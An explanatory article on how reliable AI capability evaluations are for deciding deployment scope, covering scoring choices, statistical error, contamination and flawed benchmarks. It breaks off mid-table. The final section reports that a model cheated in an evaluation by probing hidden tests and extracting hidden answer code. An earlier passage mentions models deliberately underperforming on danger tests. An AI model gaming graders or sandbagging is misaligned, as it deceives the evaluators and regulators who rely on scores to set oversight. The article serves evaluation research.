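# Reliability of AI capability evaluations used to decide deployment scope

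## What capability evaluations are used to decide

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, grade the results and summarise the grades in a score. Developers, organisations that buy AI products, and regulators use these scores to decide a system's deployment scope, meaning which tasks it may perform, for which users, and with how much autonomy and human review.

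Researchers have long used benchmarks, which are shared sets of test tasks, to compare methods and track scientific progress. Stanford HAI's 2025 policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* describes how people now treat a model's benchmark score as a stand-in for its usefulness in the world, often without evidence that the two go together. In a July 2026 post, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI wrote that it needs accurate measurements for deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed evaluations risk "misrepresenting safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. OpenAI had just estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a widely used coding benchmark were broken.

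### The parts of an evaluation

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI developer Anthropic, defines a common set of terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and evaluators usually run several because a model's output varies between attempts. A grader, which may be a computer program, another AI model or a human expert, checks some aspect of the work. If the task is to book a flight, success depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A grader that reads only the written exchange can pass a system that wrote "Your flight has been booked" without making a reservation.

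The model and its harness come between the task and the grader. The model is the trained program that turns an input into text or commands. The harness is the software around it, which gives it tools, memory and instructions during the test. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces the word to software testing, where engineers use a "test harness" to run code under controlled conditions. Some AI researchers still use "harness" for the software that hands out tasks and collects grades, so a reader of a technical report may need to check which sense the writer intends.

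When evaluators test an "agent", a model set up to work through many steps with tools, they are testing the model and its harness together, as Anthropic points out. *PLE* (2026), a set of 85 engineering tasks, tests models in combination with different harnesses. Its evaluators ran one model, Claude Opus 5.5, in seven harnesses, three times per task in each, with a limit of six hours per run. They graded the finished files outside the agent's workspace so that it could not reach the grader or the reference answers. This produced seven average scores for the same model, so a statement such as "the model scored 60%" is incomplete without the name of the harness.

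The arithmetic of a score also involves choices. *Harness-Bench* (2026) splits each task into modules, gives each module a weight, and adds a safety gate:

score = g × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … )

Here each x is 1 if the system passes every check in that module and 0 otherwise, the weights w sum to one, and g is 1 if the system passes all safety checks and 0 otherwise. In one example, the task is to clean up a file of sales data. The system passes three modules and fails the fourth, a report with a weight of 0.21, so it scores 0.79. If it had disclosed sensitive data, it would have scored zero. An evaluator who required success on every module would have given the same work zero.

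Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score is an inference about capability, not a direct measurement of it. Treating a score of 0.79 as "79% capable" means accepting someone's view of what the task consists of and how much each part matters. In their experiments, reported performance depended strongly on the evaluator's assumptions.

### Deployment scope as a ladder

Deployment is seldom a matter of yes or no. The same system can work under very different amounts of supervision, and four rungs are enough to show the range. Take a system that handles requests to renew prescriptions:

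1. *Suggestions only.* The system recommends a renewal or a refusal. A physician considers the advice and does the prescribing herself.
2. *Action after approval.* The system prepares the renewal and sends it to the pharmacy once a physician has approved it.
3. *Action with sampled review.* The system sends renewals on its own, and physicians check a sample of them afterwards.
4. *Unsupervised action.* The system sends renewals and nobody routinely checks them.

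Autonomy scales are much older than current AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote operation of undersea vehicles, and to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers rely on. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has four levels, from pure assistance to near-complete autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its discussion of the approver role raises the question of how to keep people from granting approvals they have stopped reading. A system classified at the second level can operate at the fourth in practice.

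The prescription example is real. TechTarget reported that Utah began a pilot in January 2026 in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system acts first and physicians review every decision afterwards, which falls between the second and third rungs. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, so no phase reaches unsupervised action.

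Deployment scope includes what a system may do as well as how it is supervised. Doctronic's system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It must also keep to a fixed list, which initially had 192 drugs. A regulator who trusts a system a little more can lengthen the list, admit more kinds of patient or loosen the review, but evidence that supports one of these steps may not support another. Utah later set a narrower scope for Nolla Health, whose app prescribes eight topical acne medicines. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 weekly afterwards, then spot-check at least 10% a month.

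Under the Doctronic agreement, the system moves to the next phase after a set number of patients. The agreement lists several measures for the first phase, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no minimum for any of them. HealthDay noted that two companies that joined later, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the same order of review for August AI, which handles refills. Prescribers check refills before they reach patients and move to checking them afterward only in later phases. Requiring approval gives the regulator a natural point at which to ask for a score, but does not determine what score would be good enough.

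### Competence thresholds and danger thresholds

Capability evaluation scores inform two different decisions. One is whether a system is competent enough for a task. A competence threshold is the score a system must reach before anyone trusts it with the task, so a high score widens the scope of deployment. In the Utah pilot, the worry is that the system might be too weak and miss a drug interaction or renew a drug the patient should stop taking.

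Developers also worry that the most capable general-purpose models may be too capable. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes tests for abilities that could help people build biological or chemical weapons or automate serious cyberattacks. Developers name these abilities in advance in published safety frameworks. A model that reaches the danger threshold for one of them may need stronger safeguards, or a further assessment of the remaining risk, before release. Developers therefore treat a high score on these tests as a reason to narrow deployment and are reassured by a low one.

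The same measurement error therefore has opposite effects depending on whether a high score permits or restricts use. A hospital might require 90% on a test of summarising patient records. If a system whose true performance is 86% happens to score 92%, the hospital gives a false approval for work the system cannot do well enough. A developer might restrict any model that scores 50% or more on a test of hazardous skills. If a model whose true level is 46% scores 52%, the result is a false refusal, and legitimate users lose access they could safely have had. If the errors lower the scores instead, the hospital rejects a good system and the developer releases a dangerous one without those restrictions.

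| | Competence threshold | Danger threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Score too high** | False approval: an unfit system gets the task | False refusal: a safe model stays restricted |
| **Score too low** | False refusal: a fit system stays out of use | False approval: a dangerous model goes out widely |

An error does this damage only when it moves the score across the threshold. If a hospital requires a score of 90%, an error that gives a system 94% when it truly performs at 97% does no harm, because the system passes either way.

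Whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate a model's capability therefore depends on the decision. The same test can inform both risk assessment and product choice. The Frontier Model Forum lists SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software-repair tasks, among the tests that give insight into a model's potential for autonomous action, and a company choosing a coding assistant can use the same score to judge coding skill. If faulty grading rejects correct solutions, the company may pass over a good tool, and the developer may underestimate what its model can do unaided.

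The two decisions also call for different test conditions. If a model refuses to answer, a buyer counts that as a failure because the work remains undone. In a test for danger, the same refusal may make the model look safer than it is, because the model may still have the knowledge and give it to a user who finds a way around the refusal. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to check whether a low score reflects a real limit, a refusal or deliberate underperformance. Results also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. A danger test needs to elicit the best performance a determined misuser could obtain, while the hospital needs to know what its own staff will get in routine use.

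### Reliability and validity

The terms "reliability" and "validity", from educational and psychological testing, help distinguish the ways a score can fail. Reliability is the degree to which a score would stay the same if evaluators repeated the test with other runs, tasks or graders. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from the score.

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable but wrong, and repeated weighings will never reveal the error. If its owner concludes from a reading that she weighs 72 kilos, her conclusion is invalid. If she concludes that she has lost a kilo since March, her conclusion is valid, because the extra two kilos cancel out. Validity therefore depends on the conclusion being drawn, and even a perfectly accurate scale would be poor evidence that its owner can run ten kilometres.

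Stanford HAI offers a short procedure for assessing claims about AI, which is to establish what is claimed and what was tested, then see whether the two match. For example, in its application to Utah, Doctronic cited a study of 500 remote urgent-care consultations in which its system's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The claim at issue, however, was that the system could renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. That work involves confirming the drug and dose, asking about side effects, checking interactions with everything else the patient takes, and noticing when a blood test is overdue. Urgent-care consultations overlap with it only partly, so the 99.2% figure is indirect evidence for renewals, even if repeating the study would give the same result. The company did present the pilot as the place to test its system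 on renewals.

Evidence that would close such gaps is scarce across the field. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) names predictive validity, meaning whether a score forecasts performance in real deployment, as one of the standard requirements that AI evaluation has neglected. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and reports that researchers have properly validated few, if any, of them. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the American standards agency NIST acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

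### Who decides, and what they see

The developer makes the first decision about deployment and has access to the most evidence. It can read full transcripts, rerun failed tasks, try other harnesses and inspect the training data. It usually sets its own danger thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them, which is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the staff who build a model and the staff who assess it.

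A buyer, such as a hospital or a software firm, usually starts from the scores the developer chose to publish, which can be sparse. On social bias, for instance, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that recent commercial releases often report a single accuracy figure from one benchmark. A buyer can partly fill such gaps by running a private trial on its own work. Anthropic tells teams building agents that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a great start. Most organisations can manage that many, but such a small set will only reveal large differences.

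Regulators see what a law or contract requires the company to share. Under the Utah agreement, Doctronic sends monthly reports with the number of renewals its system accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed, user complaints, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations when they reviewed them. The system passed the other 28% to a physician, and the reviewers judged 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

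In March 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the limited evidence from before the pilot's launch and the lack of any plan for independent evaluation afterwards. The state's own Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April called for its immediate suspension. Utah kept the pilot going but has since let more people see the evidence. The Office began an independent review, and in October the state brought in outside evaluators alongside its new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

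More data helps only if it bears on the decision at hand. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, whose operators report crashes and the moments when a human takes over. These counts may be accurate without showing how safely the car drives. Utah's figures need similar care. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. But a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request during that time, so the record reflects the system and the practitioner together. The next phase depends on how the system performs when no one checks a renewal before it goes out.

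## How much evaluation scores vary by chance and by test conditions

If a hospital requires a score of 90%, the risk that it approves a system whose true score is 86% by luck depends mostly on the number of tasks in the test. Scores also vary with test conditions, such as the harness or the company that hosts the model, and adding tasks does not reduce that variation.

### The standard error of a pass rate

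*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool of similar questions. The decision-maker wants to know the average score over the whole pool, which the test score estimates. The standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true average.

For a test with pass-or-fail grades, the derivation is short. Let p be the system's true pass rate, and count each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. A pass has probability p and lies 1 − p above the average. A failure has probability 1 − p and lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

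p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent results add up, so the total of n results has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that total by n to get a pass rate divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a system passes 80% of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true pass rate, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 72% to 88%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks. In a private trial of 20 tasks, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

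The same arithmetic gives the hospital's risk of accepting a system that falls below its standard. A system with a true pass rate of 86% will score at least 90% about 16% of the time on a test of 100 tasks, but less than 0.1% of the time on a test of 1,000. A hospital that cannot run more tasks can require a score somewhat above its real standard. The gap between the two is called a guard band.

The difference between two systems' scores is less certain than either score, because it includes the errors of both. If each system scores about 80% on its own set of 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of 4 points, and the difference has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points. Miller recommends giving both systems the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Systems tend to fail the same tasks, and this comparison removes the variation they share. If the correlation between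 their results is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 4 points. A five-point lead would still be weak evidence that one system is better. Developers commonly print the highest score in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead.

### Related tasks and repeated runs

The formula holds only if the tasks are independent, and many benchmarks contain groups of related ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A system that misreads a passage will probably get several questions wrong at once. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for questions that belong to the same group:

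(corrected standard error)² = (standard error)² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every pairing of one question with a different question from its group. Each product is positive when both scores are above the average or both are below it. The sum is therefore large when scores within a group tend to be high or low together, and close to zero when they are unrelated.

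Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that correcting for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The test's 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten versions each, the corrected error was 1.9 times the uncorrected one, and on another reading test it was only 1.1 times. A company that draws all its trial tasks from one client or one software project should expect a similar loss of precision.

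Repeating the test on the same tasks helps, but only up to a point. Each task has its own probability of success for a given system, and results vary around that probability from run to run. If evaluators run each of n tasks K times and average the results, then

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs/K)/n

In Miller's worked example, the tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the variance between runs is twice the variance between tasks. Running each task twice reduces the total variance by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. Repeats can never remove more than two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks. For the same reason, running 100 tasks five times each does not produce 500 independent results.

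### The reliability coefficient

A standard error of 4 points matters little if systems differ by 30 points and a great deal if they differ by 3. The reliability coefficient takes account of this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter that applies the theory of educational testing to AI, defines it as the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between systems. In simplified form,

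reliability = V(systems)/[V(systems) + V(tasks) + V(runs) + V(graders)]

where V stands for variance. The last three terms are errors from the luck of which tasks the evaluators drew, from variation between runs and from disagreement between graders.

Suppose the true pass rates of a mixed group of systems have a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a variance of 100. A test with a standard error of 4 points adds an error variance of 16, so its reliability is 100/116, or 0.86. Among leading systems whose true pass rates have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same test has a reliability of 9/25, or 0.36. The test can therefore separate strong systems from weak ones, but its ranking of the leading systems mostly reflects chance.

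Separating the error by source shows where to spend money. Suppose that, of the 16 units of error, 8 come from tasks, 5 from runs and 3 from graders. Running every task twice removes 2.5 units and raises reliability among the close rivals from 0.36 to 0.40. Doubling the number of tasks instead halves the error from both tasks and runs, which raises reliability to 0.49. If graders caused most of the error, the money would be better spent on extra graders.

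Many evaluators never measure how much scores depend on the grader. Raw agreement between graders can mislead, since two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Statisticians therefore use measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance. In a survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, *Measurement Without Validity* found that 26 reported no such measure. The papers were chosen to cover the main ways evaluations go wrong, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. *Measurement Without Validity* also cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues on customer-service tasks, in which agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which AI model played the customer.

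A judge model that always favours the first of two answers will look reliable because its error is consistent.

A single coefficient can also hide a loss of precision among the best systems. In the Stanford chapter's model, a task that a system passes with probability P provides P(1 − P) units of information about the system's ability, which is 0.25 units when P is 50% and less than 0.01 units when P is 99%. A benchmark can therefore still separate weak systems well after it has stopped distinguishing between leading systems that pass nearly every task.

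### Average success and consistency

Two systems with the same average success rate can fail in very different patterns. Suppose one succeeds 90% of the time on every task, independently on each attempt, while another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Evaluators write "pass^k" for the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed and "pass@k" for the probability that at least one does. The first system has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43%, and a pass@8 of almost 100%. For the second, both are 90% on a task chosen at random.

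Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that if a system always fails on the same tasks, the user can find those tasks and guard against the failures, for example by leaving the tasks out of the deployment scope. The user can't do this when the failures fall on different tasks from run to run.

The comment draws on a study by the same group. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use "reliability" for how dependably an agent behaves, a broader idea than the stability of its score. They borrowed four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill:

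- *Consistency*: whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness*: whether it copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changes in data format.
- *Predictability*: whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- *Safety*: how often it breaks set rules, and how serious the consequences are.

One measure of consistency averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's estimated success rate on each task. An agent that always passes or always fails a task scores 1 on it, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with only five runs per task its expected score is 0.2, so the measure slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents.

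The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times, then tried five rewordings of the instructions and introduced random tool failures.

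Accuracy rose much faster than agent reliability over the 24 months. The overall reliability index, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA it became no better a guide to which answers were right. Recent models broke far fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Consistency of results stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.

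These results cover two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and an AI judge graded safety. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero wherever they could. They warn that agents may be less consistent at the higher settings that sometimes give the best accuracy. The comparison of trends also depends on which measures they averaged, since a point on their index is not the same as a point of accuracy.

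In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan comment on an earlier version with 14 models and describe two ways their conclusion could be wrong. First, the trend they found could continue in a straight line, which would lead to perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt it will, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the previous one. Second, accuracy might rise so high that the pattern of the remaining failures stops mattering. For autonomous work with high stakes, they place that threshold between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, based on their judgement rather than the experiments.

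### Showing that failures are rare

Pass rates that high are difficult to verify. Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate q, and an evaluator runs n independent tests without seeing a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.0. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the bound is about 3/n. After 100 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean tests. If one test fails, the evaluator needs about 4,700 tests in total.

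Suppose physicians reviewed one recommendation for each of the 250 patients in the first phase of Utah's pilot and found no serious errors. The upper bound on the serious error rate would then be 1.2%, or about 1 in 83. That would be useful evidence against frequent mistakes, but it could not rule out a rate of one fatal error per 1,000 renewals.

The tests must be independent and resemble the cases the system will encounter in use, so running 30 tasks 100 times each does not count as 3,000 tests. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the same kind of one-sided test to hazardous abilities in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* One success shows that a model can do something, but it takes many trials to show that the model cannot do it often enough to matter. They argue that current practice rarely provides such evidence.

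### When a finite test can support a wider claim

Deployers usually want to know how a system will perform in more situations than they can test separately. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026, ICML) shows when results from a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. Its positive result concerns average performance in several environments, such as different hospitals.

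An evaluator can use one shared pool of tests for several deployment environments if they overlap. If they have nothing in common, the evaluator must in effect test each one separately, and the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of environments. For example, a shared pool might contain equal numbers of routine and complex cases, with a system passing 95% of the routine ones and 70% of the complex ones. To estimate the pass rate at a hospital where 80% of cases are routine, the evaluator weights each routine result by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each complex result by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which gives 90%. For a hospital where 30% of cases are routine, the same results give an estimate of 77.5%.

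Large weights make the estimates noisier. For an environment with distribution p and a test pool with distribution q, Wu and colleagues measure the mismatch by the average of (p/q − 1)² over the pool. In the example it is 0.36 for the first hospital and 0.16 for the second. They call the worst mismatch in the family, under the best possible choice of pool, its χ²-radius, or V. To estimate all m environments to within ε, with a probability δ of error, it is enough to run a number of tests on the order of

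(1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε²

The number of environments now enters only through its logarithm, so adding more has little effect as long as V stays small. The result requires that the evaluator know in advance what mix of cases each environment contains, and that the pool include every kind of case that occurs in any of them. For example, the guarantee does not cover a hospital that treats a kind of patient missing from the pool. The result also extends to infinitely many environments if a finite set of them closely approximates the rest.

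A claim that a system is correct on every task is much harder to support, because the system could concentrate all its errors in a small region that the evaluator never tests. Wu and colleagues prove this for simple logical circuits. For example, an input of 40 binary digits has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Suppose a circuit either never fails or fails on one block of 2,001 consecutive values at an unknown position. An evaluator who tests 137 million inputs has a 75% chance of missing the block.

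This does not conflict with the 3/n bound, because the faulty circuit fails on only about 1 input in 550 million and so performs very well on average. The impossibility matters when even a single error is unacceptable, or when someone may deliberately search for the inputs that cause failure. Evaluators can overcome it only if they know how the system's structure links its errors on untested inputs to its behaviour on tested ones. In one family of logical functions, for example, any incorrect function disagrees with the correct one on exactly half of all inputs, so random tests soon expose it. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks but have not proved them.

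### The effect of test conditions

All these calculations assume that the evaluator gives the test in one fixed way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, used different prompts and temperatures to test OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its post *why benchmarking is hard* reports average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw scores vary about as much without changing the set-up. The formula for the standard error gives 3 points for a single run of this size, so a spread of 6 points is unsurprising.

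Larger effects appeared when models worked as agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair problems, changing the harness (which Epoch AI calls a "scaffold") moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. With 500 problems, the standard error is about 2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The company hosting a model can make an even bigger difference. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6, an openly available model that many companies host, on GPQA Diamond through 15 providers. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, which reproduced the chart of results, scores ranged from below 40% with two providers to around 80% with others. Some providers rejected requests because of usage limits, and others returned empty or incomplete answers. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted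 those that still failed as wrong answers. It normally resolves such errors before publishing a score, but left them in here to compare the providers. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how much science the model knows. They still matter to a buyer who plans to use one of those providers, because its staff would meet the same failures.

Scores can also depend on the interface through which evaluators send requests to a model. Providers generally accept one standard format, which makes it easy to test many models but may not bring out the best performance of each. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Testing more tasks would reduce the standard error of each score but would not remove such a gap. Epoch AI therefore advises evaluators to use the interface suited to each model. It considers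 a shared harness usually enough for comparing models, but thinks evaluators need leading products such as Claude Code to measure the most that models can do.

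## Why reported scores come out too high

Score inflation occurs when reported scores are systematically higher than the performance readers take them to show. Unlike chance error, it does not shrink as a test gets longer. Developers benefit from high scores, but inflation can also arise without intent to deceive. A model may have trained on the answers, a grader may accept bad work, or a developer may publish only its best result.

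### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or their answers appear in a model's training data. Developers train models on huge collections of public text and code, and many benchmarks draw on the same material. A model can then reproduce an answer from training but fail on a new task of equal difficulty.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, is especially exposed to the risk that a model has seen the answers in training, because its tasks come from 12 open-source projects and the original programmers' repairs are on the public web. For each task, the model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and its solution must pass tests it can't see.

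OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company first saw signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's hidden tests require a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description does not call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a remark that this parameter was perhaps added around version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, a web framework, which is the kind of detail found in release notes. On a 500-task test, 31 tasks make up 6.2 percentage points of the score. Contamination added at least that much to GPT-5.2's score if the model could not have solved any of the 31 without such knowledge, though some of the passes may have been good guesses.

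OpenAI then probed three models from different developers: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the original repair and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to elicit details the other model remembered. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each reply contained. Where the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the details itself. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact wording for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of one task's description and repair, including line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

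These results prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores, since a model may remember a fix that it could also have worked out.

Evaluators can also look for contamination by searching the training data for passages from the test, but outsiders rarely have access to that data. Another method is to hide part of a test item and ask the model to fill it in. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result in which GPT-4 inferred hidden answers from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in 57% of cases, well above chance. Evaluators can also write new tasks of the same difficulty and see whether the score drops.

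Wohnig and colleagues propose keeping tasks secret until the test, replacing a fixed share in every round and publishing the retired ones. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in the questions, and how well it works depends on who has access. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a largely private set of very hard mathematics problems, and has exclusive access to part of it. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, report that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

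An agent can also find the answers during the test. The Decoder notes that an agent with web access may come across the original dataset or pages that republish it. To prevent this, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes each project's history after the reported bug, because that history contains the human fix, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Tests that accept incomplete work or reject correct work

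Suppose a task asks for a function that reads dates in three formats, but the hidden tests cover only one. A solution that handles only that format will pass. Benchmark designers can look for such gaps by submitting deliberately incomplete solutions and checking whether they fail.

Faulty tests can also lower scores. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description doesn't mention. A model that fixes the bug but gives the function a different name fails. In another task, the original programmers fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

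OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they found. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws:

- 35.5% had tests that demanded particular implementation details.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out.
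- 5.1% had other problems.

These shares come to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that solved every other task and none of these 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for legitimate improvement. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

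OpenAI's audit sampled tasks that models often failed, so it was much better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. Models tend to pass a test that accepts incomplete work, which makes the task less likely to appear in such a sample.

In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither review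 covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so any broken tasks among them remain uncounted.

The two reviews differed most on lenient tests. The engineers named low coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Such tasks could therefore inflate scores by at most roughly 4 to 9 points. Most of the other faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, which tend to lower scores.

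The leading model's 80.3% pass rate amounts to about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Lenient tests could explain only some of these passes, since low coverage was the main fault in about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. To pass the others, the model must have met a requirement that the task did not state clearly, whether by studying nearby code, by luck or from memory. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though it was rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified.

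Correcting a benchmark can raise scores. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores were higher on the new version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The leading model, Claude Fable 5, reached 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems. If every error had caused the grader to reject a correct answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version. These errors would have mattered little to a buyer comparing models, but anyone using the old scores to judge how close AI had come to expert mathematics would have underestimated it.

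### Systems that exploit the grader

A system can also pass a test by exploiting the way evaluators grade it. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found so much cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not settle on a score. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol included code in some intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

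METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon. Each task has a length, which is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day. It then calculated the result in three ways:

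| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
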